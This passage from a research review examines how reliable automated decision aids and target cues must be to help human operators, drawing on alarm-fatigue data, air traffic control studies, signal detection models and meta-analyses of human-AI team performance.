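However, people do not always adjust to the quality of the aid. In the second experiment in *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, participants watching road scenes ignored warning sounds that included false alarms, whether or not the sounds were highly reliable. The hazards were visible on the road, so the sounds may have added too little to be worth attending to.

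### Evidence from working life

Some workplaces produce more alerts than operators can check. *Connectedness, Cognitive Load, and Human-AI Oversight in Cyber Operations* (2026) cites figures from Vectra AI, a security company. On average, a team defending computer networks receives 4,484 alerts a day, cannot deal with 67% of them and considers 83% of them false. If these figures are right, a team has time for about 1,480 alerts a day, and only about 760 of the 4,484 are true. A team that picked alerts at random would miss about two-thirds of the real attacks. Analysts instead learn which classes of alert have harmless local causes and ignore those. This is a better strategy than probability matching because it uses information about the individual alert.

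The same paper cites hospital studies in which 85% to 99.4% of alarms were invalid and intensive care nurses faced up to 350 alarms per bed per day. As a result, staff responded more slowly to real emergencies.

Air traffic controllers seem to behave differently. Their computers warn them when two aircraft are about to come too close together. In *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) looked for a cry-wolf effect in radar records surrounding 497 of these alerts at five control centres. For each alert, they checked whether it was true, whether an aircraft changed course, how long the response took and whether the aircraft ended up closer than the rules allow.

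Overall, 47% of the alerts were false. Centres with more false alerts did not leave more true alerts unanswered, respond to them later or let more aircraft get too close. Wickens and colleagues concluded that there appeared to be no cry-wolf effect.

This result is compatible with the laboratory findings. About half of the alerts were true, and ignoring a true one could lead to a collision, so under the cost rule, acting on alerts would be justified even if the PPV were far lower. Controllers could also check an alert on the radar display they were already watching. Under similar conditions, the students tested by Manzey and colleagues rarely ignored alerts unless they had a third task.

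Even so, the study is a weak test of whether controllers heeded the alerts. It compared only five centres, so it could have missed a modest effect, and the centres may have differed in traffic and staffing as well as in false alerts. Controllers also often acted before the alert came, which means they had spotted the problem themselves. A controller who ignored the alerts but watched the traffic closely would have left much the same radar record. The records therefore can't show how much the alerts contributed, although they do show that false alerts did not stop controllers from dealing with real conflicts, which matters most for safety.

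Other estimates of the false alert rate are higher. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that nuisance alerts made up 62% of conflict alerts for aircraft flying between airports and 91% of warnings that an aircraft was too low. They based these estimates partly on whether and when controllers responded, so some true alerts that controllers ignored may have counted as nuisances.

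Some systems are far worse than any that Wickens and colleagues examined. In *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers’ situation awareness* (2024), experts reviewed 315 conflict alerts issued over 11 months in a West African airspace and judged 313 false. At that PPV, acting on every alert without checking would make sense only if ignoring a true alert did more than about 156 times as much harm as responding to a false one. That may well be the case when a collision is possible. But the controllers there received a true alert only about once every five or six months, and a study in which half of the alerts were true is weak evidence of whether people would keep heeding such a system.

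## How reliable must an aid be to help?

An operator who completely ignored a poor aid would do about as well as one with no aid. A poor aid does harm when the operator accepts its wrong answers, or when checking its marks takes time and attention away from something more useful. Researchers usually put the crossover reliability, at which an aided operator does as well as an unaided one, at about 70%. For example, *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes a critical threshold of 70% to 75%, below which people may do worse with an aid than without one.

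Some simple arithmetic shows why one figure is unlikely to fit every operator. Suppose an operator working alone is right in a share p of cases. With an aid of reliability r, the operator accepts its answer without checking in a share w of cases and judges the rest as well as before. The share of correct answers is then

w × r + (1 − w) × p

This is larger than p whenever r is larger than p, so the crossover equals the operator's own accuracy. It is 65% for someone who is right 65% of the time alone, and 90% for someone who is right 90% of the time. If attending to the aid also lowers overall accuracy by c, the aid helps only when

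r > p + c ÷ w

With w at one half and c at 5 percentage points, the crossover rises by 10 points. It falls if the operator can recognise some of the aid's mistakes, because wrong answers then harm performance less than the formula assumes.

Operators could avoid nearly all of the harm by ignoring any aid that is worse at detecting targets than they are, but they often rely on such aids too much. According to Wickens and Colcombe, people depend less on an aid as its reliability falls, but below about 75% they may keep using one they would do better without.

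### Where the 70% figure comes from

*The Benefits of Imperfect Diagnostic Automation* (Wickens and Dixon, 2007) collected experiments that compared people using an imperfect aid with people using none. Its abstract lists 20 studies, but *Separation Management* (Rein, Masalonis and colleagues, 2012), which reviewed the work for the US Federal Aviation Administration, gives the number as 16.

To qualify, a study had to let participants see all the raw information the aid used, include an unaided baseline, and report enough detail to calculate the aid's reliability. Participants also had to know that the aid made mistakes, because they had seen some in training or the experimenters had told them. The 70% figure therefore doesn't cover the first failure of an aid that people believed to be perfect.

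The studies yielded 35 comparisons between an aid and the baseline. Wickens and Dixon scored each one by statistical significance: +1 if people did significantly better with the aid, −1 if they did significantly worse, and 0 if the difference was not significant. A few comparisons scored +2 or −2. For example, if people did worse with an 80% reliable aid than with none, and worse again with a 60% reliable aid, the first aid scored −1 and the second −2.

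Wickens and Dixon then fitted a straight line to the scores, with reliability as the predictor. The line rose with reliability and crossed zero at a reliability of 0.70, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.63 to 0.77.

Scoring by significance discards a lot of information. A large benefit and a barely significant one both score +1. Significance also depends on the number of participants as well as the size of the difference, so the same benefit could score 0 in a study of ten people and +1 in a study of a hundred.

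### A second estimate, from effect sizes

Rein and colleagues repeated the analysis with effect sizes, calculated as the difference between the aided and unaided averages divided by the standard deviation. Psychologists usually call 0.2 small, 0.5 moderate and 0.8 large. A negative value means people did worse with the aid.

They kept nine of the 16 studies and added three others. Most of those they dropped either lacked a comparable baseline or compared it only with the average of several aids of different reliability. The 12 remaining studies gave 34 effect sizes, and the best-fitting line was

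effect size = 7.11 × reliability − 4.64

The line crosses zero at a reliability of 4.64 ÷ 7.11, or 0.65. It predicts a small to moderate harm from an aid that is 60% reliable (7.11 × 0.60 − 4.64 = −0.37) and a fairly large benefit from one that is 75% reliable (7.11 × 0.75 − 4.64 = +0.69). If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with the 75% aid would do better than about three-quarters of unaided people, compared with only about 36% for the average person with the 60% aid.

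These predictions are very uncertain, because reliability accounted for only about a quarter of the variation in effect sizes. To measure the uncertainty, Rein and colleagues refitted the line a million times, each time using 34 effects drawn at random from the original 34, with repeats allowed. The middle 95% of the crossovers ran from 0.39 to 0.72, so the data are compatible with an aid that helps even when it is wrong more often than right.

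Even this interval is probably too narrow. The resampling treated the 34 effects as independent, but many came from the same participants, for instance when a study measured both errors and response time.

Rein and colleagues also tried to predict the effect from other measures of the aid's accuracy. Neither the hit rate nor the PPV was reliably related to it. Higher false alarm rates seemed to go with smaller benefits, but the trend reversed when they removed four extreme results. False alarms and misses may still matter, because each measure leaves out part of the aid's behaviour. For example, the miss-prone aid in Dixon and colleagues' tracking experiment had a PPV of 100% even though it missed four failures in five.

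Schuler's newer meta-analysis doesn't provide another estimate of how reliable an aid must be to help, because it doesn't compare people's performance with an aid to their performance without one.

### The harm came from two dual-task experiments

Rein and colleagues list every effect size with the aid's reliability and whether participants had other tasks. Sorting the list by whether participants had other tasks shows where the crossover comes from.

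| Studies | Effects | Aid's reliability | Positive | Zero | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single task | 19 | 67–98% | 19 | 0 | 0 |
| Two dual-task studies by Dixon, Wickens and McCarley | 10 | 60–80% | 1 | 0 | 9 |
| Other studies with several tasks | 5 | 67–88% | 3 | 2 | 0 |

All nine negative effects come from two studies by one research group, the gauge-monitoring experiments with the simulated drone and the tracking task. Wickens took part in both studies and McCarley in one. The same two studies supply every result for aids less than 67% reliable. It is therefore unclear from the data whether people did worse because the aids were poor or because the people were busy. Rein and colleagues point out that the other ten studies alone would give no crossover.

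Two results suggest that the task mattered a great deal. One of the drone experiments also tested an 80% reliable aid, for which the line predicts a large benefit of about +1.05, but the observed effects were −0.33 and −0.02. Galster and colleagues (2001) tested a 67% reliable aid in an artificial visual search with no second task. The line predicts an effect of only +0.12, but they found +3.23 and +2.89.

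Fitting a line to just the 19 single-task effects gives a slope of about 1.3 instead of 7.11, and the line stays above zero at every reliability. It therefore predicts that even an aid that is always wrong would help, which makes sense only if people learn to do the opposite of what the aid recommends. These studies are best read as giving no information about where a crossover would be.

Six of the 12 studies tested aids at two levels of reliability, and in all six the more reliable aid had better effects. These comparisons are fairer than comparisons across studies, because the task and the type of participant stay the same. So the evidence that more reliable aids help more is stronger than the evidence for any particular crossover.

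No single-task study in the reanalysis tested an aid below 67% reliability, and every single-task study of search or detection found a benefit. The common claim that cues below 70% reliability harm visual search therefore goes beyond these data. In one of these studies, by St. John and Manes (2002), the poorer aid marked 75% of targets and 25% of non-targets. Only 23% of its marks were on targets (its PPV), which implies that about one object in eleven was a target. The aid still helped by +1.84 on one measure and +1.02 on the other.

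Wickens and Dixon's original collection had slightly more evidence for its crossover. Five of its 16 studies found that the aid significantly worsened performance, but Rein and colleagues removed three of these because the studies didn't compare the aid directly with the baseline.

### The trouble with percent correct

Both analyses measure an aid's quality by its reliability, but an aid that never marks anything would easily exceed a 70% reliability threshold when targets are rare.

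One of the studies in the reanalysis came close to this situation. Hitchcock and colleagues (2003) had students watch a simulated air traffic display for rare events. One of the aids they tested was 95% reliable but caught only 40% of the events. Its accuracy figures imply that about 4% of cases contained an event, so an aid that never alerted would have been about 96% reliable.

The aid's sensitivity, d', is more informative here. The table gives d' for the four aids in these two studies, calculated from their hit and false alarm rates.

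| Aid | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Reliability | d' | Effect sizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| St. John and Manes, poorer aid | 75% | 25% | 75% | 1.35 | 1.02 and 1.84 |
| Hitchcock and colleagues, poorer aid | 40% | 3% | 95% | 1.6 | 0.43 and 0.50 |
| Hitchcock and colleagues, better aid | 80% | 1% | 98% | 3.2 | 0.72 and 0.89 |
| St. John and Manes, better aid | 95% | 5% | 95% | 3.3 | 5.78 and 6.46 |

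The two aids with 95% reliability differ widely in sensitivity. One has a d' of 1.6, not much above that of the 75% aid, and the other has a d' of 3.3. Sensitivity doesn't fully predict how much an aid helps either, because the tasks differed, but it does show which aids were good at telling targets from non-targets.

The Federal Aviation Administration wanted to know whether its conflict probe was accurate enough to put on controllers' main radar display. The probe is software that predicts, up to 20 minutes ahead, whether two aircraft will come too close together. Engineers had tested it on about 17,000 pairs of aircraft that came within 25 nautical miles and 4,000 feet of each other, most of which were never in danger.

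The best version of the probe was 96% reliable when every pair of aircraft about which it was correctly silent counted as a success. Rein and colleagues argue that this is too generous, because a controller wouldn't worry about two aircraft 24 miles apart and learns nothing from the probe's silence. When no correct silence counted, the best reliability was 19%. These figures are well above and well below their interval for the crossover, so the 65% criterion could not establish whether the probe was reliable enough to help.

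PPV avoids this difficulty because it doesn't count correct rejections. The best version's PPV was about 20%, or roughly four false alarms for every true alert, down from about nine before the engineers improved it. But PPV had not predicted benefit in the reanalysis, so Rein and colleagues had no threshold to compare it with. They recommended asking controllers which pairs of aircraft they would want to be alerted to, then testing the probe in a realistic simulation.

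The studies behind the crossover are just as inconsistent in how they count correct rejections. According to Rein and colleagues, some counted none, while in others correct rejections made up as much as 95% of all events. The simulated drone flights were among the studies that counted none, and including correct rejections would change the line and the crossover.

### A direct test with marked tanks

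An experiment can avoid many of these problems by varying reliability while keeping the task the same. Monfort, Graybeal and colleagues (2018) did this for the US Army in *Reliability requirements for augmented reality in visual search tasks*, with 83 students and 57 online workers. Participants looked at still pictures of grassland and clicked on every tank they could find, with no time limit and no second task. The aid placed a small picture of a tank above objects in the scene.

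One group used an aid that marked only tanks but missed some of them, while the other used an aid that marked every tank but also some houses. Each participant searched nine scenes without marks and then nine scenes at each of six levels of reliability, from 25% to 100%. The experimenters told participants that they would use six different systems in turn, some more accurate than others.

People with the miss-prone aid never missed more tanks than they had without an aid, even when it left three-quarters of the tanks unmarked. They searched for longer as the aid got worse, and found the sessions more tiring. But even a fairly small share of false marks made people miss more tanks than they had with no aid, although every tank had a mark above it. People whose aid made false marks also clicked on more houses. Overall, they were more than four times as likely to miss a tank as people with the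 miss-prone aid, and twice as likely to click on something that wasn't a tank.

False marks did more harm at longer distances. A distant tank and a distant house both look small, so people can't easily tell which marks are true. Monfort and colleagues concluded that an aid needs to be more reliable for distant targets. If it can't be, they suggest it mark only the closer ones and leave the operator to concentrate on the rest.

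These results contradict the pattern in the reanalysis, where every single-task study showed a benefit. Evidently an aid can harm search even when people have no other task. Two aids with the same stated reliability also differed in their effects, since only one of them impaired detection, and it did so substantially.

However, the two groups did not search equivalent scenes. Monfort and colleagues fixed the total number of tanks and marked houses at 36 for each level of reliability, so they had to remove a tank for each false mark they added.

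| Stated reliability | Miss-prone aid: tanks marked | Miss-prone aid: tanks unmarked | False-alarm-prone aid: tanks marked | False-alarm-prone aid: houses marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 36 | 0 | 36 | 0 |
| 85% | 30 | 6 | 30 | 6 |
| 70% | 25 | 11 | 25 | 11 |
| 55% | 20 | 16 | 20 | 16 |
| 40% | 14 | 22 | 14 | 22 |
| 25% | 9 | 27 | 9 | 27 |

(The article gives 27 errors for the 40% level, but the total of 36 requires 22.)

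At the lowest level, the group with the miss-prone aid searched for 36 tanks and the group with the false-alarm-prone aid for only nine. People tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, so some of the harm that Monfort and colleagues attributed to false marks may have come from the shortage of tanks. The shortage could also explain why people with the false-alarm-prone aid spent less time on each scene as the false marks multiplied, since having fewer tanks to click on would have let them finish sooner. Monfort and colleagues took the shorter times as a sign that people were giving up.

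The confound is much weaker at 85% reliability, where the false-alarm-prone scenes still held 30 tanks, so a shortage of tanks is unlikely to explain any harm there. The evidence that a few false marks hurt detection is therefore stronger than the evidence for the size of the harm at 25%. The unaided scenes always came first, so tiredness could have lowered later scores, but it should have affected both groups. A better-controlled experiment would keep 36 tanks in every set of scenes and add marked houses.

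"Reliability" in this experiment also means something different for each group. It is the hit rate of the miss-prone aid and the PPV of the false-alarm-prone aid. Neither measure counts correct rejections, although the aids correctly left the 30 trees in each scene unmarked. Counting all 270 trees as correct rejections would raise the reliability of both 25% aids to 91%.

### Aids that miss most targets or guess half the time

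De Visser and Parasuraman (2011) also found that an aid can miss many targets and still be useful. Their participants supervised several simulated air and ground vehicles on a reconnaissance mission, with a target recognition aid of low, medium or high reliability. People and the aid together did better than either alone. According to Monfort and colleagues, even an aid that missed as many as 70% of targets was better than no aid. De Visser and Parasuraman reason that when a scene holds many targets, each one the aid finds leaves the operator fewer to look for.

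This task was demanding, with several vehicles to manage, so poor aids don't always do harm when people are busy. The results may differ from those of the gauge experiments because an operator with ten targets to find benefits from three correct marks even if the other seven targets are unmarked, while an operator waiting for one rare failure gets no help if the aid misses it.

The number of possible answers also matters. The ship experiments that See and colleagues review had seven possible answers. Weisgerber and Savage (1990) found that people were more accurate with an aid than without one, whether the aid was right 50%, 70% or 90% of the time. Adams (1991) found the same for aids that were right 60% or 90% of the time, with the largest benefit when the aid was accurate and the image was badly distorted. However, Kibbe and Weisgerber found no significant difference with an aid that was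 right 50% of the time.

An aid that is right half the time is well above chance when there are seven options, since a random guess would be right one time in seven, but it is no better than guessing when there are two equally likely options. Zhang and colleagues tested the two-option case in 2025 by asking 36 students to decide whether a shape was closer to a circle or an ellipse. The students had no aid, an aid that was right 82% of the time, or one that was right 50% of the time. A cartoon figure above the shape gave the aid's suggestion, and students learned after every trial whether they had been right.

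The 50% aid slowed students' correct responses compared with no aid, but it did not significantly lower their accuracy. They seem to have spent time on its suggestions and then mostly judged for themselves. In a second experiment, where the aids changed at random from trial to trial, the 82% aid made 36 new students more accurate on the difficult shapes, but both aids slowed them down. An aid can therefore be above the crossover for accuracy and below it for speed. In another experiment that See and colleagues review, Entin and Entin (1997) found better detection with both of their aids, but decisions took about 25% longer. Participants may have spent some of the extra time calling up the aid's supporting information.

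Zhang and colleagues' first experiment may understate the harm that wrong suggestions do. They excluded four of the 36 students for being right less than half the time when the 82% aid gave a wrong answer on a difficult shape. They took this as a sign that the students weren't engaged, but students who trusted the aid too much would probably score this low too.

### How many false marks per image?

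Designers of aids for image search may find it more useful to know how many false marks operators can cope with than how reliable the aid must be. See and colleagues describe two experiments with radar images that measured this tolerance.

Jauer and colleagues (1986) found that an aid that made three false marks per image did not help people designate the target. They were correct 67% of the time with or without it. Accuracy rose to 90% with one false mark per image and 93% with none, but the difference between one and none was not significant.

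In an experiment by Fulkerson (1980), the aid always marked the true target and added one, four or eight false marks. People were significantly faster and more accurate than without cues only when there was one false mark. Results with four false marks did not differ significantly from results with one, and Fulkerson concluded that up to four were acceptable. That conclusion is generous, because performance with four false marks was not significantly better than with no cues.

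See and colleagues set the limits at four false marks per image and a hit rate of 70%. The two experiments support a stricter limit of one or two false marks per image. Either limit will depend on the imagery, since a false mark on open ground takes less time to dismiss than one among trees.

Becker, Hayes and Gorman (1991) asked observers to rate the tactical value of simulated aids on a scale of 0 to 100. Only aids with a hit rate of at least 70% and no more than one false mark per image scored above 50, and none scored much above 60. These ratings agree fairly well with the performance results, but relying on opinions instead of testing performance is risky. In the tank experiment, people trusted the two kinds of aid about equally, although one kind harmed their detection far more.

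### The operator's own skill

Most of the evidence for benefits comes from students and other novices. Rein and colleagues warn that an experienced air traffic controller already performs well, so an aid that is 80% or even 90% reliable might do more harm than good. The same prediction follows from the formula at the start of this section, because the reliability an aid needs in order to help rises with the operator's own accuracy.

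*Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* compares novices and certified screeners using the same aid. The screeners detected prohibited items much better, with an average d' of 2.31 compared with 1.32 for the novices. The aid clearly improved the novices' detection, with an effect size of 1.13. For the screeners, the effect size was 0.14 and could easily have been due to chance. The difference between the groups' benefits fell just short of significance for detecting that an item was present but was significant for locating it in the image.

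The aid did not make the screeners' detection worse, so this experiment doesn't show a crossover for them. But it shows that a benefit measured with novices may largely disappear when skilled people use the same aid. An army or airport considering an aid should therefore measure how well its own operators detect targets without it, on the images they search at work and while they do their other usual tasks.

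## How much of the possible benefit do operators obtain?

An aid above the crossover reliability improves an operator's accuracy, but the pair may still do worse than the aid alone. Suppose an operator judges 77% of images correctly alone and 88% with an aid that is right 93% of the time. The aid raises the operator's score by 11 points, but because the operator sometimes overrules the aid, the score is 5 points lower than if the operator had always followed it. The pair also falls short of the best score possible from combining the operator's evidence with the aid's.

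If a person has to make the final decision anyway, the aid is worth having if the person does better with it than without it. Comparing the aided person with the aid alone shows whether the person improves on the aid's answers. Performance under the best combination of the two is the most that better training or displays could achieve.

### The best possible combination

In signal detection theory, the operator and the aid each give an image a score. Suppose their errors are independent, so that among images of the same kind (all targets, or all non-targets) one score gives no hint of the other. The best rule is then to add the two scores, weighting each by its detector's sensitivity. Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, give the sensitivity that results:

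d'(team) = √(d'(person)² + d'(aid)²)

If half of the images contain targets and neither detector is biased towards one answer, a person with a d' of 1.5 is right 77% of the time and an aid with a d' of 3.0 is right 93% of the time. The ideal pair has a d' of √(2.25 + 9), or 3.35, and is right 95% of the time, so the person adds at most two percentage points. Two detectors with a d' of 1.5 each would gain much more from working together, going from 77% to 86%.

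This ceiling requires the aid to report its score. A cue that only marks a place or leaves it unmarked hides whether the score was just above the threshold or far above it. Meyer and Kuchar calculated the ceiling for such yes/no aids and found that a small correction to the formula comes close to it:

d'(team) ≈ √(d'(person)² + d'(aid)² − 0.3 × d'(person) × d'(aid))

For the same pair, this gives 3.15, or 94% correct, if the designer sets the aid's threshold to suit the pair. If the designer instead chooses the threshold that makes the aid most accurate on its own, the pair can get at most 93.8% correct, half a percentage point more than the aid alone.

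Both formulas assume independent errors, which is often optimistic. Fog, camouflage and a coarse image make a target hard for software and people alike. If r is the correlation between the two scores among images of the same kind, the ideal becomes

d'(team) = √[(d'(person)² + d'(aid)² − 2r × d'(person) × d'(aid)) ÷ (1 − r²)]

When r is 0.3, the ideal pair in the example is right 93.7% of the time, and when r is 0.5, the person adds nothing. If the person tends to do well on images that are hard for the aid, r is negative. When r is −0.3, the ideal pair is right 97.5% of the time, so how the person's errors differ from the aid's can matter more than how many errors the person makes.

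### How far to shift after an alert

In 1985, Robinson and Sorkin proposed a model of how an operator should use a yes/no aid. Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, call it the contingent criterion model. The aid judges first, and the operator then looks at the image with one of two criteria, demanding less evidence of a target after an alert and more after silence. If both kinds of error are equally bad, the best settings are

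best beta after an alert = (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV

best beta after silence = NPV ÷ (1 − NPV)

When half of the images contain targets and an unbiased aid is right 93% of the time, 93% of its alerts are correct (PPV) and so are 93% of its silences (NPV). Beta should then be 0.075 after an alert and about 13 after silence, so the operator should overrule the aid only when the evidence in the image favours the opposite answer by at least 13 to 1.

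Meyer and Kuchar point out that the ratio between the two beta settings depends only on the aid's accuracy. A skilled operator and a novice should make the same proportional change to beta, whatever the consequences of the two errors.

People usually adjust too little to a cue, as the soldiers with a biased detector did. Meyer and Kuchar review an early experiment in which people listened for a faint sound while a visual cue suggested when one was likely. Listeners gave the cue too little weight unless it was highly accurate. When it was, they seem to have stopped listening carefully, although listening was still more reliable than the cue. In another experiment, people looked for a slightly longer line among 16 lines in four groups. A cue helped only when it indicated which group to look at, not when it merely suggested that a longer line was present.

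An operator who doesn't shift performs like a person with no aid, and one who shifts much too far performs like the aid alone. If the person and the aid are about equally sensitive, neither mistake makes the pair perform much worse than the person or the aid would alone.

### Seven ways of combining two opinions

Bartlett and McCarley measured how close people using an aid come to the best possible performance in three experiments with 113 adults. Each image was a square of random orange and blue dots, 52% of them in one colour, and participants had to say which colour was more common. They judged 100 images alone and 100 with an aid that had a d' of 3.0. The researchers told participants that the aid was right 93% of the time, and after every image participants learned whether their own answer was correct. In two of the experiments the aid also gave a number for the strength of its evidence,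 but participants did no better when they had this number.

Participants were right about 84% of the time alone and 90% with the aid. They would have scored 93% by copying it.

The researchers then calculated how well each participant would have done with each of seven strategies. The third column below gives the result for a person with a d' of 2.0, who is right 84% of the time when working alone. The last column gives the gap that Bartlett and McCarley found when they pooled the three experiments. They calculated this gap from each participant's own ability, so the two columns don't match exactly.

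| Strategy | What the person does | Expected d' | How far real people fell below it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted averaging | Averages the two scores, giving the better judge more weight | 3.61 | 1.00 |
| Equal averaging | Averages the two scores equally | 3.54 | 0.92 |
| Best contingent criterion | Shifts by the ideal amount after each answer from the aid | 3.27 | 0.69 |
| Either one | Answers "target" if the person or the aid thinks so | 3.09 | 0.46 |
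| Better judge | Always follows whichever is more accurate | 3.00 | 0.29 |
| Matching | Sides with the aid in 93% of disagreements | 2.90 | 0.11 |
| Coin toss | Settles each disagreement at random | 2.42 | −0.27 (people did better) |

(The experiments had no targets as such, so orange counted as the target.)

People came closest to the matching strategy, but their answers show that they weren't using it. Siding with the aid in 93% of disagreements would require leaning towards its answer much more heavily than participants did. On a scale where zero is neutral, the best criteria for participants would have averaged −1.19 after an "orange" cue and +1.19 after a "blue" one. Their estimated criteria were −0.54 and +0.60. Those shifts would suit an aid that was right a little under 80% of the time, but participants knew that this one was right 93% of the time.

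A second account fits the data equally well. Participants may have given in to the aid at random when they disagreed with it, some almost never and others almost always. Bartlett and McCarley thought the small criterion shift more plausible because it describes a tendency participants shared. The two accounts predict different mistakes, because an operator who shifts the criterion too little overrules the aid mainly when the image seems clear, while one who gives in at random is just as likely to overrule it on a vague impression.

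*Identifying inefficient strategies in automation-aided signal detection* (Tikhomirov, Bartlett and colleagues, 2023) tested the accounts with numerical readings at two levels of difficulty. The best fit was a mixture in which people adjust their criterion on some trials and defer to the aid on others. If that is right, teaching operators to shift their criterion further would correct only part of the problem.

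### Larger losses with better aids

Operators seem to obtain less of the possible benefit when they have to search for an object. In *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task*, people looked for a knife in coloured X-ray images with the 93% reliable aid from the 2021 study. They did about as well as the coin-toss strategy predicts, and changing how often knives appeared or when the aid gave its answer made little difference.

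Face matching produced a similar result. *Benchmarking automation-aided performance in a forensic face matching task* (Bartlett, Carragher and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed five experiments in which people decided whether two photographs showed the same person. Facial recognition software improved their decisions, but people using it consistently did worse than the software alone, and their scores were again closest to those of the least efficient strategies.

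In a conference talk, *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, McCarley (2020) reported that pairs of people combining their opinions were substantially more efficient than one person using an aid with a d' of 3.0.

Operators fall further short of the possible benefit as the aid becomes more reliable. Bartlett and McCarley, in *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, compared aids that were 60%, 85% and 96% reliable. Only the two better aids improved people's sensitivity, yet people came closest to the best performance possible with the 60% aid. This is partly because a poor aid deserves little weight, so people who underweight every aid will look efficient when the aid is poor.

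Munoz Gomez Andrade, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Leaving money on the table*, found the same pattern with 127 people and extended it to task difficulty. Participants had most reason to follow the aid when it was most reliable and when their own task was hardest, but they fell furthest below the ceiling in these two situations.

People respond somewhat to an aid's reliability. Loft (2023), in *Automated decision aids*, studied an aid that advised people whether two aircraft would come into conflict. Compared with working unaided, people were more accurate when the advice was right and less accurate when it was wrong. An aid that was 75% reliable influenced their choices less than a more reliable one. When people correctly overruled wrong advice, they took longer than they did on matched trials without an aid.

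### The evidence from other fields

The same gap appears well beyond target detection. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. The tasks ranged from classifying images to writing, and every experiment measured the person alone, the AI alone and the two together.

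People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but they did worse than the better of people alone or the AI alone by 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). The combination beat both by 0.46 when people outperformed the AI, but fell 0.54 below the AI when the AI outperformed people.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI. They illustrate this with a study in which the design and the AI's accuracy were the same across different tasks.

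| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Too little use of the AI would explain much of the split, even without any difference in judgement. People made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems. If they give the AI too little weight, their results stay close to their unaided level, which is good when they judge better than the AI but bad when they judge worse.

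The independent-error formula helps separate the two explanations. For the hotel reviews, it gives a ceiling of about 73%, so people had almost nothing to add and could only lose accuracy by disagreeing with the AI. For the birds, the ceiling would be about 86% if there were two equally common answers, but people reached 90%, so they must have had more information than two independent opinions provide. Either they were good at the images that the AI got wrong, or it helped that some of them were given descriptions of where the AI was accurate.

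Later work has questioned how general the loss is. *Confirmation bias*, a 2025 paper on the supervision of AI, notes that Vaccaro and colleagues found no overall effect among the studies from 2022 and 2023. In *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) recoded all 74 papers in the meta-analysis and found that only 10 had told participants the right answer after each case. Without that feedback, people had little chance to learn when the AI was reliable.

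In studies with feedback, the human and AI together did better than the better of the two alone by 0.12 standard deviations. In studies without feedback, they did worse by 0.17. Neither figure was clearly different from zero. The difference was larger when the AI explained its answers, with a gain of 0.30 with feedback and a loss of 0.31 without it, but the gain comes from only 24 effect sizes and could also be zero. None of the studies varied feedback while keeping everything else the same, so some other feature of the experiments may explain the difference.

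Feedback alone is not enough. Bartlett and McCarley's participants received it on every trial, including 50 practice trials with the aid, and still did worse than the aid by itself.

The loss also appears in newer research. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and analyse experiments with generative AI. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 across 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. Only 171 of the effect sizes included a measurement of the AI alone, and in those, people with AI performed 0.35 worse than the better of the two working alone. Vaccaro et al. checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage. They also excluded simple classifiers, so the analysis provides little direct evidence about target cueing, though it does suggest that more capable AI has not eliminated the loss.

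### What the person still adds

Given 1,000 images, half of which contain targets, the aid from the earlier example (d' of 3.0) would get 933 right and 67 wrong on its own. The operator (d' of 2.0), using the best contingent criteria, would correct about 25 of the errors and overturn fewer than 10 of the right answers, for a total of about 949 right.

Even this ideal operator would accept more than 60% of the aid's mistakes, because most of them look convincing to someone with only a moderately clear view of the image. Following a wrong cue is therefore weak evidence of automation bias when the aid is more accurate than the operator. A real operator who ended with 900 right answers, as Bartlett and McCarley's participants would have, must have overturned at least 33 more of the aid's correct answers than of its errors.

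Looking harder at every image won't solve this unless the operator can tell which of the aid's answers to doubt. *When Should a Decision Maker Ignore the Advice of a Decision Aid?* concludes from a simple probability analysis that people without some ability to recognise when the aid is likely to be wrong do better to routinely accept or routinely ignore its advice than to weigh it case by case.

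Operators may have that ability when they know something the aid doesn't. A soldier who knows that a friendly patrol is due on a certain road can correct a "hostile" label there, even if the software is good at recognising vehicles. An aid may also fail on a kind of target that was absent from its training images but is easy for a person to see. These are the cases of negative correlation, where a person who is less accurate overall can still raise the pair's accuracy by several points.

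People don't always make use of strengths that complement the software's. In the original face-matching experiments, the software sometimes erred only on pairs of photographs that people working without it judged correctly more than 89% of the time. Participants often accepted those errors, and they overruled many of the software's correct decisions on other pairs.

An alternative is to give the person and the aid different parts of the task. Only three of the experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis did this, and their average gain of 0.22 over the better of the person or the aid alone could easily have been chance. The 2026 analysis found better results where people and AI divided the work, although those studies may also have differed in other ways. Target cueing often divides the work already, as when the aid finds a distant figure and marks it with an arrow, and the soldier zooms in to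 look for a rifle. Because the soldier then has a closer view than the aid had, formulas for two judges of the same image understate what a person can contribute.

Software can also combine information for operators. In *Decision support improves information integration and criterion placement*, McCarley, Knight and Fletcher (2024) studied people who had to identify military contacts from several cues at once. A decision aid improved both how they combined the cues and how well they adjusted their criterion to the base rate.

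Accuracy is an incomplete measure of an operator's value because it counts every error equally. Vaccaro and colleagues note that it can make sense to keep people involved if they prevent rare but very serious mistakes, even when the AI is more accurate on average. For example, an operator who lowered the pair's overall accuracy by three points but caught most of the friendly vehicles labelled as hostile might well be worth keeping. To test this, an experiment would have to score those errors separately and include enough of them to estimate how often operators catch them.

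## Does it help to show how reliable or certain the aid is?

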